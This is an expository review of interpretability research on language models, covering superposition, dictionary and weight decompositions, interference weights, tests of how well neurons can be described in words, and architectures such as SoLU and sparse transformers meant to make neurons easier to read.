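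These numbers show that the standard scores are weak tests, but calling the third baseline "random" is an overstatement. Each of its directions had to keep a dot product of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which allows a learned part of length up to 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02, so a direction can remain mostly random and still respond mainly to one real feature.

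Korznikov and colleagues tested this more directly with artificial data, where the true features are known. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. When some features were much rarer than others, all four dictionary designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and TopK recovered 43%. All four found mostly the common features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered only three of the 3,200. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong features, even when the data are known to contain superposition.

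Méloux and colleagues compare such results to a brain-imaging study that seemed to find activity in a dead salmon because it had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. That correction removed the false finding, but they argue that it would not solve the identifiability problem in interpretability.

### Clean features and messy weights

Even with a perfect dictionary, the circuit would be hard to read, because features still have to pass through a narrow residual stream. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) illustrates this with the 2022 storage model, whose effective connections between features are the entries of WᵀW. In the triangle, each feature should connect only to itself, so the ideal diagram has three connections of strength 1. The actual diagram also has six of strength −½, such as one from "snow" to "tax". Two thirds of the connections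 therefore have nothing to do with the task, even though all the features are named correctly.

One way to define an interference weight is as the difference between an observed connection and the one a network would have without compression. Another is to remove a connection and see whether the loss rises. Both take too much computation to apply to every connection in a large model.

When Olah and colleagues trained two copies of the model from different starting weights, the real connections were positive in both, while the interference weights were unrelated between the copies. When they then compressed a more complicated computation, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small connections would no longer separate them.

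In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then wrote out all of the roughly 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" instead supports "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make the predictions worse, but other paths normally outweigh it.

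Turner and colleagues scored connections in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove a connection, so a harmful connection has a negative value. Effectiveness measures how much a connection changes the predictions, for better or worse. They estimate it as

½ E[Varₚ(a)],

where a lists how much the connection adds to the score of each possible next token. The variance weights each token by its probability p, and E is the average over the training text.

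A large connection to an implausible token has low effectiveness. Suppose that one connection adds 3 to the score of a token with probability 0.0001, and another adds 1 to the score of a token with probability 0.1. If a connection affects only one token, the variance is a²p(1 − p). The effectiveness is half of that, or about 0.00045 for the larger connection and 0.045 for the smaller one. In the trained model, the connection to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". When the team ranked these connections by effectiveness, the connection to "E" came second.

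A connection's size was misleading for some features but not others. Some of the largest connections from a feature for Chinese text were helpful, but the largest from a feature for the ends of French and other European words supported Arabic script. Across the model, nearly all of the most effective connections were helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But 47.6% of a random sample of connections had positive average helpfulness, and even a stricter count would leave tens of millions of helpful connections in a model with 2.9 million parameters. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require an estimated 2.4% of connections, or about eight million.

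Interference therefore explains some of the mess, but not most of what remains after pruning. Turner and colleagues suspect that the same computation would need fewer connections in a better basis. Several of their transcoder's features were still polysemantic.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by tracing one prompt at a time, which is a major reason Anthropic did so for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most features are inactive on any one prompt, so researchers can ignore their connections, but the resulting circuit may not apply to other prompts.

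### Computation without a nameable part

Researchers first hoped to use dictionaries to list all the features in a model and perhaps check that none was dangerous. Paulo and Belrose point out that this seems to assume a single objective decomposition. It also requires what some researchers call the strong feature hypothesis, which says that all of a network's computation passes through directions that each stand for something a person could name. Superposition does not imply this, because a network could store thousands of variables in overlapping directions, and many of them might make sense only as steps in its own calculation.

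Even if a dictionary of learned features perfectly isolated the position signal in GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects, a description based on the words around the signal's strongest activations would probably miss its role.

A network can also follow a rule that no part of it represents. The modular addition network always wraps around correctly at 113, but no neuron or direction stands for "subtract 113 if the sum is too large". It wraps around because it uses waves that repeat. No dictionary of the network's activations, however large, would contain an entry for that rule.

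Even when a feature matches a familiar concept, its name may leave most of how it works unexplained. Bricken and colleagues' Hebrew feature might depend only on the letters, or it might also depend on grammar. "Hebrew text" would be an accurate name in either case, although the circuits would be very different.

Dictionaries are still useful because many directions have names and predictable effects. But even a complete list of features could leave out part of the algorithm.

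### Decomposing the weights

Some researchers now divide a network's weights, instead of its activations, into parts. The weights perform the computation, whereas a transcoder only approximates it with functions of a different form. An early method needed as much memory for each part as for the whole network. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the method also recovered known mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings.

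Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a later method from Goodfire, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, to a complete four-layer language model. It writes each weight matrix as a sum

W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ, plus a small remainder.

Each term, or subcomponent, reads the activations along one direction vᵢ and writes along another direction uᵢ. A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the number of necessary subcomponents while keeping the output nearly the same when the others are partly or fully removed.

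The requirement covers any combination of removals, not only the removal of all unnecessary subcomponents together. If two subcomponents have opposite effects that cancel out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it. A test that only removed them together would class both as unnecessary. The method therefore searches for the most damaging combination of removals during training.

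This requirement should also discourage splitting a mechanism into near-copies. If five near-copies each handled different texts, four would count as unnecessary on any given text, but the search could switch on all five at once and make the output about five times too large. Braun and colleagues tried between half and four times as many subcomponents as in their main run, and the number in use hardly changed, whereas the number of transcoder items in use grew with the size of the dictionary.

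The method divided 24 weight matrices of the 67-million-parameter model into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were ever used appreciably. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) were necessary at any one token. Many had simple names. One in an attention layer responded to "and", "or" and "but", and another to forms of "to be" and related words. A language model rated the subcomponents' examples about as coherent as those of ordinary transcoders.

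Linsefors argues against superposition in MLP neurons partly from counts like these. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, more than the number of subcomponents in use in its attention and MLP layers combined. However, this count would exclude a subcomponent that was fully necessary less than once in a million tokens, and theory predicts that mainly rare features share neurons.

The decomposition also leaves out some of what the model does. With all the subcomponents switched on, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the subcomponents estimated to be at all necessary, it rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Some of the missing performance could depend on rare features. A more persistent search for damaging combinations than the one used in training also broke the decomposition completely, although Braun and colleagues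 do not think it should withstand every such search.

Olah and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the weights of separate circuits may not sum to the network's weights. Suppose a network has to double two features that share one dimension in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A single weight of 2 doubles both. Each circuit would also need a weight of 2, but their sum would be 4. One can call the shared weight a single part, but that becomes less natural when the features overlap only partially and each needs a slightly different weight.

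A discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the forum LessWrong suggests that the paper's method would also have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. There would then be no text on which a removal test could show that one circuit was necessary and another was not.

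## Tests of how well neurons can be described in words

Researchers turned to dictionaries and weight decompositions largely because they had failed to describe neurons. Most of the discouraging results date from 2021 to 2023. In 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic reported that neurons in newer language models are much easier to describe. But they used different models, tests and standards for what a description has to cover, so the old and new percentages aren't directly comparable.

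### One neuron in three collections of text

Researchers usually name a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether the name depends on where the texts come from. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, a Google language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about what a song means. Among Wikipedia passages, it responded most strongly to events with a date, and in novels, to sentences in which someone takes out an object.

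Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the strongest examples or a random draw. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. However, they also saw a pattern in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

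Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours, which resemble each other whatever the direction represents. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the neighbours change with the collection. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one found 23 patterns in 40 directions and another found 40 patterns in 25 directions.

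A few directions kept a meaning across collections. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency either rose or fell steadily as the activation rose in all four collections. Chance alone would produce this in fewer than one in ten million pairs. But within a single collection the figure was 23% to 30%, so most of the relationships found in one collection did not hold in all four.

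The "neurons" in this study were axes of BERT's last-layer output vector, which corresponds to the residual stream, not the hidden units of an MLP layer. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so one would expect its axes to look about as meaningful as random directions. The result is therefore weak evidence about MLP neurons, but the warning about datasets applies to any name based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly.

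### Scoring a description by simulation

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated both the naming and the testing. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*.

1. GPT-4 reads the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activate the neuron most, together with the activation on each token, and writes a short description.
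2. Another copy of GPT-4 gets only the description and a text, and guesses the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, which is 1 for perfect guesses and about 0 for guesses that have nothing to do with the neuron.

Correlation was a cheap substitute for a better test, which puts the guesses into GPT-2 in place of the real activations and measures how much the model's predictions change:

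score = 1 − D(guesses)/D(mean).

D(guesses) is the average change in the predictions when the guesses are used, and D(mean) is the change when the neuron is held at its average activation. If using the average activation changes the predictions by 0.010 and using the guesses changes them by 0.004, the score is 0.6.

Most descriptions scored poorly. According to OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8. Cammarata recalls that 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the team's most generous measure. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147 on a mixture of strongest examples and random texts.

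Bills and colleagues also ran a version of the procedure that adjusts both the direction and the description. Starting from random directions in layer 10, it reached an average score of 0.718. So the layer has directions that are much easier to describe than its neurons, as superposition predicts. But a search for describable directions will find them whether or not GPT-2 uses them, and later work on random networks has made this a serious concern.

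The score also rewards descriptions that are too broad. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the feature responds ten times in 1,000 tokens, five times after each word, and "stop" occurs another ten times in other contexts. The description "the word 'stop'" then has a correlation of about 0.7 with the real activations, as does "'stop' after 'don't'", which misses half of the cases. But a scorer usually picks texts in which the feature is active. If those texts contain only one other "stop", the correlation for the broad description rises to 0.95, while the narrow one stays at about 0.7.

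*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) held the best of Bills and colleagues' descriptions to a stricter standard, under which a neuron had to fire on every text that expressed the described concept and on no others. The descriptions had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, so false alarms and misses were both common. Changing the neurons also gave little evidence that GPT-2 used them to represent the described concepts.

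Bricken and colleagues had a human rater score neurons and learned features without knowing which was which. The rater gave each one up to 14 points for criteria such as how specific the proposed meaning was and how well the examples fitted it. The median neuron scored 0, which, according to Cammarata, meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about its meaning. The test covered one layer of 512 neurons in a very small model, but it did a lot to persuade the field that neurons were the wrong unit of analysis.

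### Ninety percent of neuron poles

Cammarata's 2026 audit concerns Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. He estimates that roughly nine in ten poles mainly do one thing, though often with a few related offshoots. About 7% do two related things, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He calls the audit preliminary and included a number mainly because early readers wanted one.

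Counting the positive and negative poles separately makes sense for models whose neurons can be strongly negative, because each pole can have its own role. It also gives a higher percentage than counting whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one main role, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then 81% of neurons have one main role on each side. A single name for a neuron would often have to cover two unrelated things. GPT-2's neuron activations hardly go below zero, so this problem did not arise in 2023.

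The estimate also depends on which activations are considered too weak to count. Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. A Donald Trump neuron responds weakly to people close to Trump and the hats his supporters wear. Cammarata says that including weak activations tends to add related things and seldom makes a neuron illegible. In the small samples he has studied more closely, about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when he considers only strong activations.

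Researchers don't agree on what counts as a "strong" activation. It can mean a fixed top percentage of all activations or everything above some fraction of the neuron's maximum, and a neuron that rarely fires will look quite different under the two rules. For example, the top 3% of a million activations is 30,000. Many of these may be tiny compared with the maximum, and a person reads perhaps a few dozen of them.

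It can also be unclear what counts as one job. Cammarata mentions closely related idioms in two languages, which could be one job or two. He does not think the distinction matters much, because he cares more about why things share a neuron, and he attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalization. But it matters a good deal when testing names. "Main job with related offshoots" would cover a neuron that responds to "diy" and "do it yourself", but a description that mentioned only the letters "diy" would fail half the time.

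### Prediction, simulation and writing

Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions more rigorously in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts. Each of its MLP layers is divided into many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. On each token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

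This makes naming easier, since a description can be wrong about most weak activations without missing much of what the model does on average. Weak activations may still matter. If some of them supply a fact needed at one token in 10,000, and removing them raises the loss there by 5, the average loss would rise by only 0.0005.

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron to describe it. They also traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, and grouped its firings into modes by these connections. Two firings share a mode if the network processes them alike, even if the texts look unrelated. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. *NeuronScope* (2026) also splits a neuron's activations into clusters and describes each one separately, but it groups them by meaning. One neuron in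 the paper has a cluster for causation and another for uses of a preposition.

Tigges and colleagues then gave the descriptions to a model that had to predict, simulate or trigger the neuron.

| Test | Result | An error that the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text | The description is too broad |
| Simulate strong activations token by token | Restores 73% of the restorable damage from ablation | The description is wrong about weak activations |
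| Write text that makes the neuron fire | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens | The description leaves out a second mode |

Passages that nearly fit a description would test it better than random ones. A random passage will rarely contain "stop", so the description "the word 'stop'" would do very well even if the neuron fired only when "don't" came first. High accuracy can also hide many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and a description is right about 95% of the passages in which it fires and 95% of those in which it doesn't. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the description would match 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and 4,995 in which it doesn't.

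Like Bills and colleagues' ablation score, the simulation test measures whether the guesses can replace the neuron's real activations in the model. But the 73% cannot be compared with the scores from 2023, because it covers only strong activations and is a share of the damage that could be repaired, not of all the damage.

Writing new text is the most convincing of the three tests in one respect, because the description can't just fit a pattern in the existing corpus. But it mostly tests what activates the neuron most strongly. Tigges and colleagues, who accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, found a neuron for Colorado that also responds, rarely, to tornadoes. Someone could write text about Colorado that produces a record activation in that neuron without discovering its response to tornadoes.

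### What "John" adds to two different sentences

All of these methods start with what makes a neuron fire. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that this leaves out the effects of its firing. A neuron that fires on full stops might cause later layers to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. These two neurons would fire most strongly on the same examples but would need different names.

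*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggested that naming neurons by their output might be more reliable across datasets. It studied neurons that promote one next token, and argued that such a neuron should do the same thing in any kind of text. Each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two parts of a varied collection of text, which gives some protection against the problem in BERT.

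Shone and Dunlap develop this idea with the "John" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, which fires for both the password cracker and the Gospel author. From these inputs alone, it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron.

Its activation is

SiLU(g · h) × (u · h),

where h is the residual stream, and g and u are two lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, close to zero for very negative numbers and close to z for large positive z. The first factor works as a gate. When the gate is closed, almost nothing gets through, whatever the second factor is. When it is open, the second factor decides the sign.

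When this neuron's gate is open, its activation is always negative. For example, if the first sum were 2 and the second −3, the gate would let through SiLU(2) = 1.76, and the activation would be 1.76 × −3 = −5.3. The neuron always adds its activation times the same vector w, so here it would add 5.3 times −w, which raises the score of "John". If each unit of −w raised that score by 0.1, the neuron would add about 0.53 to it for both the hacking prompt and the Gospel prompt.

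So "adds 'John'" is a short and accurate name for the effect, and it shows what two otherwise unrelated inputs have in common. Reading w without checking the sign would have given the wrong name, because w lowers the score.

However, the name "adds 'John'" does not help predict when the neuron fires. Someone who knew only the name might expect the neuron to respond to a question about the singer of "Imagine", and would have to run the model to find out. A circuit diagram has to show both what makes the neuron fire and what it does when it fires. The short name leaves out how the neuron is triggered, which requires the earlier part of the network to recognise two very different subjects.

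Shone and Dunlap read the effects with the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages such tables over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) point out in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average, and they get better readings by grouping similar activations first.

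With this lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is narrower than polysemanticity in the usual sense. A neuron can only add w or −w, so it can't have a different effect for each trigger. They tested whether the vector w itself mixes unrelated concepts, so that a neuron which should add "John" also adds "Tuesday" every time. Under one simple picture of superposition, this would happen constantly, so their result is good evidence against it.

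It is weaker evidence against the others. Three neurons can jointly identify "social security" even though each responds to many other phrases, so the meaning is in their sum. A lens that turns vectors into words is also likely to find words, but some features have no obvious word to promote, such as GPT-2's pointer to the position of a repeated name or one coordinate of a helix. Finding few neurons that add *two* clear concepts is compatible with many neurons adding none.

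Two of their other findings support giving each neuron one name. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented things related to the fact.

In a second post, Shone and Dunlap also tested the names on practical tasks. Without training anything, they selected neurons using the passages that activated them most strongly, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Such tests are useful because a plausible but wrong name should lead to a neuron that does the task badly.

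### A smaller share of a larger number

Tigges and colleagues' figure of 92.2% comes from one model. inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Of these, 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the neurons. inneratom-ai fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

| Dense family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
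|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose. The falling share helps someone who wants to know what one neuron does, because each neuron matters on fewer tokens, but someone who wants to explain one prediction has more neurons to account for. If Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B held for the largest Gemma, the 2% to 4% that nobody understands would be 5,700 to 11,400 neurons on every token.

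The 7.8% figure for the mixture-of-experts model excludes one shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons. When they ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12%.

*The Expert Strikes Back* found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the difference is larger when the router uses a smaller part of the network for each token. One reason could be that the router limits which tokens reach each neuron. For example, a neuron might respond to both weekdays and river names but belong to an expert that receives only words about time. Its strongest examples would all be weekdays, and the name "weekdays" would pass every test on the tokens it receives.

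inneratom-ai looked for this effect in two models by dividing the tokens into groups with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. In these two models, then, much of the apparent cleanness comes from the sorting. It may not be so in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed, and inneratom-ai had not yet run the check there. But I would not call the sorting an illusion in any case: if the router always keeps river names away from a neuron, the neuron never has to deal with them.

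None of this directly tests the 90% figure, because a neuron can be necessary on few tokens and still have several functions. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to do that.

### Gibberish, jailbreaks and system prompts

Descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results came from and lists some that would be harder, including gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). Researchers often want interpretability for these inputs because nobody can predict the model's behaviour on them by analogy with ordinary text.

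Earlier work had already raised doubts about whether a neuron's description would hold on new text. BERT's neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset, and OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring descriptions might do very poorly on unfamiliar text, since they only describe a correlation. Tigges and colleagues' agents go beyond the corpus by writing new text, but they write it to fit the description, so it will seldom reveal what the description has missed. A stronger test would have one agent look for text that strongly activates the neuron even though the description implies it shouldn't.

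testingthewaters also proposes a simple minimum standard: an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does. Detecting that a neuron for Colorado fires on a passage about Denver wouldn't meet it.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The models changed in both design and size. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and its neurons apply a nonlinear function to a single weighted sum. Neurons in Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 multiply two weighted sums, and Arora and colleagues suspected that this helped keep their neuron circuits small. Bills and colleagues had already found that training models with different activation functions improved the scores, so the design of neurons affects how well they can be described. Size is a less promising explanation, because scores in 2023 got worse as the explained model got larger, and the models of 2026 are much larger than GPT-2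 XL.

Better tools would have helped too. Bills and colleagues got higher scores with a stronger explaining model, and higher again when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description, though it still did worse than people. The agents of 2026 can run experiments on a neuron and follow its connections to see how later neurons use it. The "John" neuron shows how much a neuron's apparent messiness can come from examining it in only one direction.

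The third change is in what researchers require of a description, and I find it the hardest to set aside. In 2023, a description had to predict all of a neuron's activations, including weak ones. In 2026, it may cover only one pole, only strong activations, or a main function and related minor ones, and it may describe the neuron's effect instead of what activates it. Each of these choices has good reasons behind it. For example, weak activations contribute little to the average loss, and the two poles have opposite effects. But each choice would have raised the 2023 scores without any change to the network.

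Two experiments would separate the causes of the improvement. The first would run the new agents on GPT-2 XL. If they described its neurons about as well as Qwen3-32B's, then GPT-2 XL's neurons were describable all along and the earlier tools were inadequate. The second would apply the old simulation score, over the full range of activations, to Qwen3-32B. If its neurons also scored badly, most of the improvement would be due to the new definitions.

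### New words for features

One reason OpenAI gave for why a description might fail is that a neuron may represent a single concept for which people have no word. No scoring method can fix that, because scoring can only rank descriptions that people can write. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose making new words. They treat interpretability as a communication problem between humans and machines that have different concepts. They say a good new word is general enough to use in many contexts and specific enough to convey something precise.

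As a proof of concept, researchers made one new word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that makes the responses more varied. People already understand length and variety, and the new words let them refer to these concepts precisely when they talk to a model. Teaching people a concept that only the model has would be harder, and these examples do not show that it can be done.

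The multiplication network is an example of where new words might be useful. Number theory has a name for what one of the network's waves detects, but none for the wave with frequency 47. A word for that wave would be of little use, because another network may learn different frequencies. A word for waves over the exponents in general would apply to many networks and meet Hewitt and colleagues' condition.

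By the same standard, coining new words does not remedy superposition. In the triangle of chess, snow and tax, a word for 0.87 × (snow − tax) would describe an accident of how three features fit into two neurons, and it would refer to nothing if the triangle were rotated. Checking whether a proposed word carries over to a second network therefore gives some evidence of whether it names a variable or only a result of how the features were packed into neurons.

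*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* leans towards relying less on natural language. Many of the best-scoring descriptions were extremely vague, and if people need special training to read the explanations correctly, it may be better to write them in a programming language, where every expression has a definite meaning. That would suit waves and sums very well, but it would not help much with a neuron for the *Titanic*, because nobody knows how to write a formula for when it activates. People would have to learn a new word for such a neuron from examples. Researchers could then test the word like any other description, by asking people who learned it from one set of texts to predict the neuron's activations on texts of a different kind.

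## Networks trained to have fewer shared parts

Researchers can train a network whose parts should be easier to describe, instead of looking for better descriptions. If neurons are hard to name because unrelated features share them, penalizing this sharing during training should make the neurons easier to name. It should also make the network perform worse for its size, because sharing is supposed to let a network represent more features with the same number of neurons. Researchers have found both effects, but each has other possible causes.

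### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in the MLP layers of language models. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input xᵢ by a share that depends on all the other inputs:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

A neuron with a much larger input than the others keeps nearly all of it, while neurons with similar inputs suppress each other. So a feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, but a feature spread over several neurons shrinks.

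Models with SoLU alone performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. The table shows both steps for four neurons, leaving out LayerNorm's learned scaling.

| Inputs | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 | 1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 |
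| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.05, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

SoLU shrinks the last pattern almost to zero, but LayerNorm then scales it up to the size of the one above it. Features spread over several neurons can therefore still reach later layers through activations that look negligible.

In the paper "Softmax Linear Units", some of the authors judged neurons from SoLU and ordinary models without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without it. In a 16-layer model, LayerNorm without SoLU gave about half of the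 improvement.

An informal, unblinded check also suggested that other features had moved into the weak activations. An author sorted about a thousand examples from a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", and found that unrelated text was much more common among the weak activations after LayerNorm than before it. The team later became more pessimistic about its ratings, because a neuron's strongest examples reveal little about its weak activations, which is where SoLU would hide the remaining features.

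"Softmax Linear Units" treats the loss and recovery of performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition. But SoLU suppresses any computation that needs many neurons at once, whether or not unrelated features share them. In the modular addition network, dozens of neurons jointly compute one wave, and SoLU would interfere with that computation too.

### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, set weak activations to exactly zero so that they could no longer carry information. They trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer had 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active stayed on at each token. A language model described 100 of the neurons and then used each description to predict which of 20 new texts would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with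 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 1,024 neurons per layer, and 50% for guessing.

An ordinary model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored only 66.7%, so a shortage of neurons does not explain most of the difference. The wider model may have learned more features and used the extra neurons for them. Or ordinary training may mix features even when there are enough neurons to separate them, as Adler and colleagues suspected happened in their logic networks.

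To study how sharing arises, Korznikov and colleagues trained a smaller layer of 1,024 neurons, with no limit on how many could be active, to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the smaller layer drew most of its activity from about 150 neurons in the sparse layer. One smaller-layer neuron combined neurons that promoted body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon". This tests superposition more directly than comparing separately trained models, because both layers compute nearly the same function.

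The figure of 150 is probably too high, though. It is based on which original neurons tend to be active at the same time as a neuron in the smaller layer. Eight original neurons are always active at once, so some will be counted only because they often accompany the one that matters. The experiment also changed both the number of neurons and the limit on how many are active. Training an imitation with 8,192 neurons and no limit would separate the two effects.

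The sparse layer is also useful for checking dictionaries of learned features, because its output is always a sum of eight known vectors. A sparse autoencoder with the right number of items recovered those vectors poorly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.47, while a transcoder reached 0.71.

### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections between neurons in transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense networks, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, and kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They also limited activations mildly, leaving one in four nonzero.

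Limiting the number of nonzero weights in a network favors keeping each feature in few channels (coordinates) of the residual stream, because a neuron needs a separate weight for each channel it reads. A neuron needs ten weights to read in full a feature spread over ten channels, but only one if the feature has a channel to itself.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they held each part of the network outside it at that part's average activation. The circuits' parts, or nodes, were single neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. When the networks had the same loss on ordinary code, circuits in sparse networks had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense ones. Removing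 only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

The 16-fold difference arises partly because the team counted connections. In a dense network, 32 neurons that each read from 32 channels have 1,024 connections. If each neuron read from only two channels, the same 64 nodes would have 64 connections, 16 times fewer. Counting connections is reasonable for someone who has to trace them, but a lower count does not mean that the sparse circuit has fewer parts to name.

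### Closing a string, node by node

One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections.

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both single and double marks. The other classifies the mark, with a positive value for double and a negative value for single.
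2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key, which determines how much attention each token receives. The head uses the classifier as its value, which is the information it copies.
3. At the last token, the head attends to the opening mark and copies the classifier's value. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

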